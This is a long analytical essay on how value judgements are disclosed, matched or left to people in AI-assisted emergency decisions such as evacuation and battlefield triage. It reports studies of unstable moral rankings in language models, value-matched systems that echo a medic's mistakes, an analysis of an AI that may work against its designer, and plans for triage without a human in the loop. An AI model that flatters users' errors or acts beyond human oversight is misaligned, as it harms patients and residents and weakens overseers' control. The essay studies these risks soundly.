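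The best protection is to disclose claims that others can check. An auditor can feed the evacuation software forecasts from 0% to 40% and see where the recommendation changes. If the company states a threshold of 10% but the recommendation changes at 18%, the statement is false. This test can't show which losses the company left out, so the auditor also needs the itemised list. A goal such as "lives first" can't be tested in a comparable way, which is another reason to require companies to disclose more than the name of a goal.

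### Too much to read

A recommendation depends on dozens of choices, and during a hurricane the official may have several recommendations to read at once. Metzen notes that explaining even one value choice and its alternatives clearly is hard, that explaining all of them is harder, and that the audience must still pay close attention. Elliott accepts that complete transparency is impossible.

Intemann replies that experts need to disclose only the judgements that could foreseeably change what their audience decides, much as a doctor doesn't tell a patient every detail of an illness. Evacuation software could apply this rule almost automatically. Suppose the county regards any threshold from 10% to 25% as reasonable. If the forecast lies outside that range, the screen can show one line stating that all of these thresholds lead to the same advice, but if it lies inside, the screen should show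 the threshold at which the advice changes.

Choosing the range is itself a value judgement. If the county considers only thresholds from 8% to 12%, the software will report no disagreement at 15%, and the official who cares about lost income will again see nothing wrong. But a county can choose its range months ahead and let residents challenge it.

### Values that nobody wrote down

The cost-loss rule's designers can state its threshold, but a language model has no such number because it learned its responses from enormous amounts of text. It may not even have a stable ranking of values to disclose.

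Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with five widely used models. They gave each model pairs of moral violations, such as a physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Choices fit a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity with each pair in both orders.

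In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking by a lenient standard, agreeing with it at least half the time on every pair. Only eight sets passed when the threshold rose to nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second-least bad after it.

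Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. A company could publish that ranking in good faith, and it might still be wrong about a particular recommendation. However, the models answered without reasoning first and might do better if they could reason. People are inconsistent too. The emergency managers' attitude to risk changed with the wording of a question.

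This result is a serious problem for any product that lets a language model decide whether people should evacuate, but it affects other learned systems less. Leavitt's rescue model also learned from data, and Leavitt may be unable to explain in plain terms how it weighs each census variable. But Leavitt can still state the most important value judgement, which people made before training began. They chose to count a tract with one request for help the same as a tract with a hundred.

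Where a model's values seem stable, researchers can estimate them from its choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* does this for seven models whose answers were consistent enough to pass a test of rationality. Designers can also look for flip points, where the advice changes, by varying the number of people at risk or the burden of leaving. They don't need to understand the model's inner workings to do this. They should repeat the test with the options in reverse order. If reversing the order changes the advice, the company has no consistent value weights to state, and the county should use the model only for the forecast and set the threshold itself.

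## The case for matching the system's values to the decision-maker's

Even if a company states its system's threshold, the official still has to read it on the night, compare it with their own view of what justifies an evacuation, and overrule the software if the two differ. Matching the system's values to the official's allows this work to be done earlier. In the hurricane example, the official who thought lasting income losses should count had a threshold of 25%, while the short-term system used 10%. If the county had set the system's threshold to 25% in spring, the system would have recommended waiting at a forecast of 15%, and the official could have followed that advice without checking the system's values.

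DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the main programme testing this idea, In the Moment. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, by programme manager Turek (2024), describes the goal as algorithms for battlefield triage that share the key decision-making attributes of trusted humans. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from simulated military medicine, and none from county evacuations or civilian dispatch.

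### Where experts disagree

Developers usually train and test AI against answers that people agree on, such as that a car should stop at a red light. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) sets out a different approach for decisions where trusted experts disagree, no right answer exists and time is short. Turek argues there that "one-size-fits-all risk values" won't work in combat, because situations and commanders' intentions change quickly. The programme instead measures how a trusted person decides and builds a system that decides the same way.

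A further argument is that a system has values even if nobody sets them. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) shows this for emergency triage by comparing models' decisions on 1,248 case variants with the probabilities the same models gave when prompted. A model that recommends urgent care when it estimates an 8% chance of an emergency must have a decision threshold of 8% or lower. The models' default priorities ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. A hospital that installs such a model without setting its priorities gets a threshold that nobody at the hospital chose.

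DARPA took its evaluation method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of experts' outlines. But radiologists disagree because an organ's edge, though real, is hard to see, and medics may likewise disagree because some of them have misjudged who will survive. A system that copies a medic's choices will copy any such misjudgement along with the medic's values.

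*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the programme's earlier studies. In the last one, participants saw a severity score for each casualty, which should reduce disagreement about the facts and make the remaining differences better evidence of values.

### From a medic's choices to a matched system

Matching a system's values to a medic's first requires measuring the medic's values. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues used triage dilemmas to score people on four attributes.

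| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Treat people who are less to blame for the situation first |
| Affiliation focus | Treat members of the medic's own unit first |
| Personal safety | Put the medic's own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

A single answer reveals little about a medic's values, because a medic who usually favours their own unit may make an exception for a child. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 dilemmas per person in each scenario. They used fewer, and represented each attribute as a probability distribution, which records both the average of a person's choices and how much those choices vary.

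The second step is to steer a language model towards the profile. The simplest way is to describe the desired attribute in the model's instructions. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that has hit both a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A model without special instructions chooses to treat the thief first because the thief has the worse injuries. When instructed to give moral desert a high weight, the same model chooses to treat the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit".

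Instructions don't always work so well. Ravichandran and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on the triage dilemmas that Hu, Ray and colleagues had labelled with six attributes in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Without steering, the models made the choice that fitted the target about half the time, as would a model that gave the same answer to a target and its opposite. Instructions raised this to between 66% and 75%, so even the best model got a quarter of the choices wrong.

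These were fairly small models, but newer ones also vary. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested priorities closely across most of the range. Claude models moved in the right direction but generally not far enough. A county that asks for a threshold of 25% should therefore test the system to see what threshold it actually uses.

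Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes another method, which the company developed for the programme. The language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the system then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the medic's profile. For example, if a medic scores 0.8 on merit focus, and the model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 and "treat the other person first" at 0.9, the distances from the medic's score are 0.7 and 0.1, so the system chooses to treat the other person first. For a medic who scores 0.4, the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, so the system chooses to treat the thief first.

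Here the medic's value is a number that anyone can read, and the choice changes at 0.5. A designer can therefore match the system's values to the medic's and also state them, by showing the score and the 0.5 threshold on the screen.

The third step is to calculate an alignment score, which measures how close the system's choices are to the medic's. Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the system's and M is the average of the two, then

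JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly M would serve as a substitute for P or Q. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a medic chooses to save the larger group in eight dilemmas out of ten. A system that does so in seven out of ten has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, and one that does so in two out of ten has a divergence of about 0.28.

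A good score doesn't guarantee agreement in any particular case. Suppose the medic and the system each save the larger group in eight of ten dilemmas but make their two exceptions in different ones. Their distributions are identical, yet they disagree in four of the ten.

In the last step, people see an unnamed decision-maker's choices, rate how much they trust it, and say whether they would delegate to it. They don't learn beforehand whether it is a human or an AI, so their general opinion of AI should have little effect on their answers.

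### What the medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant, then steered one AI system towards the available profile closest to that participant and another towards the most distant. Participants judged the choices of both systems and of a baseline system with no profile.

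Participants trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own (slope B = 0.289, p < .001, r = .23). The correlation is modest, corresponding to about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

The results on delegation look stronger. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system to the baseline by 2.75. For someone evenly split between the two, that would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50% to 73%. Overall, participants chose the aligned system in 85% of forced choices. According to Kitware, raising this figure from 60% to 85% was a goal of the programme's second phase.

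Both results can be true because a medic who trusts one system only slightly more than another may still pick it every time when forced to choose. The question also gave medics no way to refuse both systems, so the 85% measures which AI they preferred, not how many would entrust a real casualty to it.

The measured attributes seem to reflect more than how people answer questions on a form. McVay and colleagues found that scores from the dilemmas predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties.

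Earlier results were less consistent. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, on two other attributes: the priority they gave to saving the most lives and the priority they gave to patients who would recover with a good quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either. In a later study with clearer dilemmas, it predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives but not reliably for quality of life.

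The team then developed a new way to score the attributes, based on how a larger group had answered the same dilemmas. When they rescored the later study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but changing a measure after seeing a weak result gives researchers another chance to find an effect, so the rescored result needed confirmation from new data. The trial with 64 medics somewhat supports the general idea, although it tested different attributes.

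*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, which appeared in October 2025 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, also reports the relationship in its title. It starts from the same premise, that expert decision-makers will disagree about triage for critical casualties.

The same month, British military medics took part in trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, an AI played a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or opposed the participant's. Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl was still analysing the results in March 2026.

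### Shared choices and shared reasons

People may trust an adviser simply because it did what they would have done. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that measured alignment this way. The 263 participants were civilians from Reddit and Amazon's crowd-work site, with no medical or triage training. Each chose which casualty to treat in four scenarios, then saw an artificial decision-maker face similar scenarios and make the same or the opposite choice.

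The researchers also varied the explanations. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically, and a third got none. Among people with the button, making the same choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button (odds ratio 0.94, p = .82). Giving no explanation seemed to lower trust, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10).

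Smith and colleagues nevertheless treat their hypothesis that explanations increase trust as supported. They also write that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest that, if anything, explanations mattered more when people disagreed. Removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the adviser had made the opposite choice and by about 0.90 when it had made the same choice. The difference between those two figures was far from significant (p = .36), so the pilot supports neither conclusion. It gives some evidence that agreement increases trust but leaves the value of explanations open. Other fields have more experiments on that question.

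Agreement on a choice can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on the choice from agreement on the reasons in a study of 121 people in the US and UK. A questionnaire measured what each participant valued, and three AI advisers then commented on eight everyday dilemmas. For a parent who puts family first and is deciding whether to accept a promotion, the advisers might respond as follows.

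| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer |
| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for your children |

When participants chose which adviser they would ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it appeals to something they care about. The study didn't measure whether the advice led anyone to reconsider.

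This preference weakened when participants thought about giving the advisers new tasks. The balance between the fully matched adviser and the one that shared only reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matched one, leaving no clear favourite. Participants also rejected every adviser more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices about consulting it to 27% about letting it draft a message and 38% about letting it act for them. The tasks for consulting and acting were the same, so the rise from 12% to 38% isn't due to harder problems.

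Everyday dilemmas are very different from triage, but the 38% helps interpret the 85% from the military trial. People can prefer a matched system to an unmatched one and still not want either to act for them. Participants with the strongest value preferences were also more likely to refuse. In choices about consulting, the third with the weakest preferences rejected every adviser 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. If emergency managers are similar, those with the firmest views about evacuation may be the least willing to use a system that shares those views.

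### Trust in motives and trust in competence

Psychologists distinguished two sources of trust in human advisers long before In the Moment began. Trust in competence depends on how good the adviser's past advice was, and trust in motives depends on how much the adviser seems to share one's values. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested both with 152 students in London.

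The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, horse riding and mining. Two advisers, a government agency and a consumer organisation, gave a figure for each. One adviser's figures typically missed the true risk by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. For the first 16 activities, students saw the true figure after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was better. For the next 16, they had only the advice.

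A photograph and short text also portrayed each adviser as agreeing or disagreeing with the student's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". An adviser's past accuracy and shared values each increased students' ratings of trust and their use of the advice. Students also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more.

Students estimating how many scuba divers die gave the more accurate adviser less weight when the less accurate one shared their values than when the more accurate one did. Value match therefore increased reliance even though a person's view of money has no bearing on the number of deaths. An official might similarly accept a poor flood forecast because the system that produced it shares the county's priorities.

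This mistake can do more harm than a match does good. Suppose the official with a 25% threshold, who puts the cost of evacuating at $150 million and the loss avoided at $600 million, can buy one of two systems. The first also has a 25% threshold, but its crude forecast gives every storm a 16% chance of a deadly flood. The second has a 10% threshold and a better forecast, which gives one storm in five a 60% chance and the rest a 5% chance. Both forecasts are right on average.

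The matched system never recommends leaving, so the expected loss is 0.16 × $600 million, or $96 million per storm. The mismatched system recommends leaving for the dangerous fifth of storms, which costs $30 million per storm when averaged over all storms. The floods it still misses add 0.8 × 0.05 × $600 million, or $24 million. The total is $54 million per storm, so the mismatched system is much better by the official's own values.

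*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh its values against its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). The paper also argues that trusting an AI with every problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its judgement of the facts, conditions that rarely hold in practice.

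None of the trust studies above measured whether matched systems would save more patients. In the Moment deliberately used dilemmas without a right answer, so its researchers could not mark choices as correct. But real triage also involves factual questions, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally. A medic who trusts a system because of its values may stop checking its answers to these questions.

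### Losing a second opinion

A matched system also tends to agree with its user when the user is wrong. Suppose a medic consistently underestimates how quickly burns patients deteriorate and treats them too late. A system built from the medic's choices will recommend the same delay, and the medic may take its agreement as confirmation. Advice from a system with a different profile would at least have given the medic a reason to reconsider.

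A perfectly matched system that copies every choice never disagrees with the user's first decision, so it can't correct a mistake. Second opinions, by contrast, were among the measures that did better in Raees and Papangelis's review of experiments from other settings.

Designers could reduce this loss by matching only the official's values. The official's threshold would determine when the system recommends evacuation, while the forecast would come from independent data and could still contradict the official's estimate. This is easier with a cost-loss rule, where the forecast and the threshold are separate numbers, than with a triage profile inferred from choices that combine both.

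A system could also show more than one profile. McVay and colleagues suggest future research on agents that help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action and see which alternatives might succeed. Ravichandran and colleagues' software already displays the answers of two differently steered models side by side, although they built it for comparing models, not for medics treating casualties. A medic could see the matched recommendation first and, if time allowed, the choice of an experienced colleague with other priorities. Park and colleagues' result suggests people may welcome such dissent if it starts from values they share.

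### When the expert's values are the wrong ones

A patient has no reason to accept an order of treatment merely because it reflects the medic's preferences. A system with a high affiliation focus would treat the medic's own unit ahead of strangers with similar injuries, and one with a high merit focus would make the thief wait. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that matching can amplify individual bias. A medic who weights quality of life heavily might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority, and the system would repeat that choice for every casualty it assessed. The same problem arises when an evacuation official's weights differ from the residents'. This raises the separate question of who has the authority to set the weights.

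The programme's first reply is that doctrine must limit personalisation. Cohn and colleagues say that these systems should complement official standards and never override them, so a medic's profile would matter only where the standards leave a choice open. DARPA also made one part of the programme responsible for legal, moral and ethical expertise. This reply works if the standards are clear. If they forbid choosing patients by unit or blame, the system shouldn't match the medic on those attributes, however much a match would increase trust.

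Limits also have a drawback when an agency can't tell whether a system shares its aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for an AI that decides whom to treat. The designer can limit the AI by fixing the share of each group that receives treatment. If the designer knows nothing about how likely treatment is to succeed, any improvement in the best case, where the AI is aligned, requires an equal loss in the worst case, where it works against the designer. Tighter limits therefore protect patients from a badly matched system but give up the same amount of benefit from a well-matched one.

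The programme's second reply is that agencies can choose whose judgement to copy. It has always aimed to match trusted experts, and a military service could select a medic whose priorities its commanders and ethicists approve. Dstl hopes an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners, so that they triage and treat larger groups more quickly.

The studies found that people trust systems that resemble them. A novice whose priorities differ from the expert's may reject the expert's system precisely when its advice would change the novice's decision. An agency that gives each medic a personal profile can expect more trust, but patients with the same injuries may then receive different priority depending on which medic reaches them. Using one approved profile for all medics would make treatment more consistent, but medics would trust the system less than if it matched their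 own values.

The programme's remaining argument is speed. Smith and colleagues contend that some decisions must be made within seconds, so human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. According to Kitware, the second phase aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop and extends the work to cyber defence. The values of a system that acts alone matter even more than an adviser's, because no medic can notice a bad match and overrule the system before it acts.

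## The case for leaving the value choice to people

Kitware's plan for systems that act with no human in the loop is one answer to the shortage of time in an emergency. The opposite view is that software should not make a recommendation whenever important goals conflict. Instead, it should supply the forecast, the options and the likely consequences of each, and a person should choose.

The fullest statement of this view is SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). SAPEA is a group of European science academies that advises the European Commission, whose emergency coordination centre asked what AI could do in a crisis and what the risks were. Eight experts led by Tina Comes, who studies decision-making in disasters, reviewed the evidence in less than six months. The report is positive about AI for weather forecasts, early warnings and damage maps, but it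 says people should not refer "morally challenging decisions and trade-offs" to an AI tool.

The Commission's chief scientific advisors added a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, it stresses that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making. The advisors also want AI tools assessed against other ways of doing the same job, as Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* reports. Inclusive decision-making requires more than leaving the choice to a human, because an official who decides alone gives residents no part in it.

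### Options instead of a verdict

In the hurricane example, the two companies' systems can recommend only "leave" or "wait". For the same forecast, a 15% chance of a deadly flood, a system built on SAPEA's principle might instead show the official this table. The figures for the partial evacuation are invented.

| Option | Cost this week | Income lost over two years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
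| Evacuate everyone | $60 million | $90 million | 0 |
| Evacuate only the lowest streets | $15 million | $10 million | 2.7 |
| Wait | $0 | $0 | 8.1 |

The 8.1 deaths are 15% of the 54 that a full evacuation would prevent if the flood came. Because the table doesn't add the columns together, the designers don't have to put a price on a death or decide how much lost income should count.

The official can still compare the options by cost per death prevented. Evacuating the lowest streets costs $25 million and prevents 5.4 expected deaths, or about $4.6 million per death. Evacuating everyone costs another $125 million and prevents 2.7 more, or about $46 million per death. An official who counts all the costs and would spend up to $11.2 million to prevent a death, the figure from the hurricane research, would choose the partial evacuation, which neither company's system could have suggested.

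### What AI can't do and what it has no right to do

SAPEA bases its case on both capability and legitimacy. On capability, it argues that AI cannot adequately represent many of the values at stake in a crisis because they are abstract and hard to formalise. It adds that AI struggles with local context and with unprecedented events, for which no training data exist.

Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date. SAPEA often writes "not yet", and mentions recent progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones. It also repeats a finding from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that complex problems with many steps remain difficult for AI, but this is no longer true of the leading models. Some models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* already followed stated priorities closely, so if a county can state its threshold, a model can probably apply it. It is less clear whether a model could represent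 a value that the county's officials have never managed to put into words.

The legitimacy claim is that AI has no mandate to make these trade-offs and cannot take part in the democratic deliberation through which people settle them. The objection would still apply to more capable software. Even if a program could predict with 99% accuracy which evacuation threshold the residents would vote for, they wouldn't have voted or heard their neighbours' arguments, which might have changed their minds. They also couldn't remove the program at an election if the evacuation went badly, as they could an elected official.

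However, AI's lack of a mandate supports a narrower rule than SAPEA's. SAPEA questions whether AI has a mandate even to support such decisions, but many human advisers have no mandate either. A consultant can recommend an evacuation, and the decision is legitimate as long as the official with the authority makes it. So the lack of a mandate means that software shouldn't decide, but it counts against software making recommendations only if people follow them so readily that the software decides in practice.

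SAPEA's account of decision support is also more permissive than its rule about moral choices. It describes optimisation tools that account for trade-offs between goals, and systems in which the AI recommends an action that a human must approve. SAPEA warns that this approval gives people real control only if they can understand and question the advice.

SAPEA found no evidence on how much human control is adequate for different uses in crisis management. *What to Automate, When, and Why?* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), which Comes also co-authored, still reports limited guidance on what to automate, when and how far.

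SAPEA borrows the idea of a "moral operational design domain" from research on human control. This domain restricts a system to tasks that it can do and also ought to do. Flood forecasting meets both conditions. Software may one day be very good at choosing which district gets the rescue boats, but a county could still decide that people should make that choice.

### Does withholding the recommendation help?

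If people follow recommendations too readily, they should decide better when the software gives them only information or a list of options. The experiments on this were done in medicine and the laboratory, so their results may not apply to an official deciding about an evacuation.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that older studies of transparent automation are a poor guide because they gave people extra information together with a recommendation. This pairing may have encouraged automation bias and hidden what the information could do alone. A fair test varies the two separately. Gegoff and colleagues designed a laboratory task that does this, in which people chose uninhabited vehicles for missions and the system was sometimes wrong.

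Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, made a similar comparison with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other medical staff from six US health systems. Each participant worked through 12 simulated trauma cases and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each case, they heard a recorded report on the patient that lasted about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish answering.

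Three of the cases had no AI support. Three had a display that collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings as the report went on. In the other six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the first format led to correct decisions more often.

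| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | .33 |
| Information and recommendation against no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | .01 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | .15 |

Only the format with recommendations was significantly better than no support. But the relevant comparison for SAPEA's view is in the last row, and it does not show whether adding a recommendation to the information helps.

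There is also reason to doubt that the recommendations caused the improvement. In about a third of the decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. The displays were the same until that point, but final answers chosen before it were correct 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone. Part of this gap arises because the early group excludes wrong answers that people later corrected, but only 16 answers changed that way. The rest may come from chance or from differences between the cases.

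A larger medical experiment compared a single recommendation with lists of options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans, which combined fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every plan, and the plans with the top rating counted as optimal.

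One group of physicians saw the plan that the AI predicted would carry the lowest risk of death. Another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
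| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI gave poor advice in these cases, yet physicians who saw a single recommendation did best. Their advantage was statistically significant over physicians who saw options to avoid, but not over physicians with no advice (p = .077). No other difference between the formats was significant.

Lists of options to consider did not protect physicians from bad advice. They raised the share of decisions that matched a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5%, with no significant difference between good and poor lists. Lists of options to avoid had little effect, except when the AI warned against good treatments, where the share of physicians who chose those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

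A single recommendation, whether good or bad, also raised the share of physicians who chose the recommended plan from 8.0% to 26.8%. But many physicians adapted poor recommendations instead of accepting them, for example by keeping the suggested fluids and changing the drugs. The share who chose a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation left physicians with more attention for the patient, and that disagreeing with it made them reconsider.

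These results are evidence against the idea that a list of options makes people think more independently. They are weaker evidence about value conflicts, because every treatment listed in the two medical experiments had the same goal, the patient's survival. One physician was frustrated to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", with no indication of why they differed. An evacuation screen could give the reason by showing that one plan prevents the most deaths and another keeps the most people at work.

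### A tool that offers several interpretations

iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, has piloted a system in crises that presents alternatives. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe the system, AISHA, which uses language models to gather evidence from many sources and check it for agreement. It then generates alternative interpretations, assigns confidence levels and lists its assumptions, while human analysts review the work at critical stages. If a market near a refugee camp closed, for instance, a system like this might suggest that the food had run out or that the traders had fled. The developers say that AISHA reduces cognitive overload and makes it easier to trace how analysts reached a judgement, but they give no figures.

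AISHA's alternatives are about what is happening, so they barely address the value choice. An analyst who knows that the food has run out must still decide whether the first lorry goes to the largest camp or the hungriest one. To help with that choice, the system would have to show the best plan for each priority and what would be lost by choosing it.

Augur, a tool for the UN project agency UNOPS, gives each disaster a combined score for impact and urgency, finds the five most similar UNOPS operations in its records, and ranks its recommendations by the strength of the evidence, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Staff also see confidence levels and caveats, which help them judge the evidence, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give urgency relative to impact. The recommendations may also carry over the priorities of past operations, even if UNOPS would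 choose differently today.

### A list has values in it too

If a designer leaves the partial evacuation out of the table, the official will probably not consider it. The designer also chooses the order of the options and which consequences get a column. In the sepsis experiment, naming a treatment was enough to make physicians choose it more often, even when it was a poor one.

Information that doesn't present options can have the same problem. SAPEA gives an example from Burkina Faso, where researchers used the same data to rank the country's communes by social vulnerability in two ways. One method relied on theory to choose and combine the indicators, and the other derived the relationships from the data. Many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other. An aid agency that saw only one ranking would have a good idea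 of where to go first, but wouldn't know that the other method gave different priorities.

Supporters of SAPEA's view can accept all this and still prefer a list, because a list at least shows the official that there is a choice to make. Designers can also compile the list by a published rule. They could include the best plan for each goal the county cares about, add compromises such as the partial evacuation, and drop any plan that is worse than another in every column. Dropping such a plan requires no opinion about which column matters more. Someone must still choose the columns, but the county can do that in advance, as with its weights.

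### People who want an answer

In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians who were shown which options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Mastrianni and colleagues' participants also ranked information with recommendations above no support, although twelve said they had ignored the recommendations and eighteen said they had considered them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think", while a surgeon found disagreement with the system unsettling.

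An official with six urgent decisions may have no time to study six tables. Medical research that SAPEA itself cites makes this problem look worse, because less experienced people in it agreed with AI suggestions faster and more often. Emergencies often put inexperienced people in charge, as staff shortages did in hospitals during the pandemic. These people have the most to lose from a bad recommendation, and may find it hardest to choose without advice.

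The best reply is that the software should withhold its recommendation only when the county's goals really conflict. Suppose the county's leaders agree that preventing a death is worth between $10 million and $20 million. At a 15% chance of a flood, the partial evacuation is better at every value in that range. At 80%, evacuating everyone costs about $8.7 million for each additional death prevented, so a full evacuation is better at every value in the range. In both cases the software can recommend an action without choosing a value within the range. At 50%, the cost is about $14 million for each additional death prevented, which falls inside the range, so the software should show the options and leave the choice to the official.

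Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which the screen shows a direct recommendation first and lets the user open other options. This is quicker and fits their results. But showing one recommendation first favors the trade-off built into the software, so the design suits sepsis treatment, where everyone wants the patient to survive, better than a dispute over whose homes to protect.

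### The trade-offs in unaided judgement

People who decide without a recommendation still make trade-offs, often inconsistently. Unaided physicians in the sepsis experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient, and fewer than half of their choices were optimal. If a county leaves the choice to whoever is on duty, residents' protection may depend on who that is, while a stated threshold would at least treat all residents alike.

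Part of SAPEA's answer is a warning about "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea that people who routinely hand hard choices to machines lose the ability to make them well. An official who had followed a threshold for ten years might not know what to do if the network failed or the software didn't cover a particular disaster. SAPEA presents this as a possibility and has no measurements of it among emergency managers. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* recommends training staff to use tools without AI as well as tools with it, which would help with the practical side of the problem.

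The other answer is that residents can question an official and demand reasons. This works only if the official knows the trade-off involved, and people who decide by instinct may not. Software can help without recommending anything. If the official chooses to evacuate everyone at a 15% chance of a flood, the screen can show that the last step costs about $46 million per death prevented and prompt for confirmation. The official may have a good reason to go ahead, such as doubts about the forecast or concern about injuries that the table leaves out, and can record it in a sentence. Even without a reason, the county has a record of the trade-off to examine after the storm.

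## Do people in emergencies follow machines too much or too little?

All three views depend on how people respond to advice. SAPEA wants people to make the hard choices, which matters most if officials follow recommendations too readily. DARPA's programme matches systems to medics so that medics will trust them enough to delegate. Value transparency helps only if officials overrule advice when they see it makes a trade-off they reject. Experiments have found both over-reliance and under-reliance, often on a large scale, but almost all tested advice about facts rather than value trade-offs.

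### A guide robot in a staged fire

The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from a mock fire in an office building. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The volunteers didn't know the study's real purpose. The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

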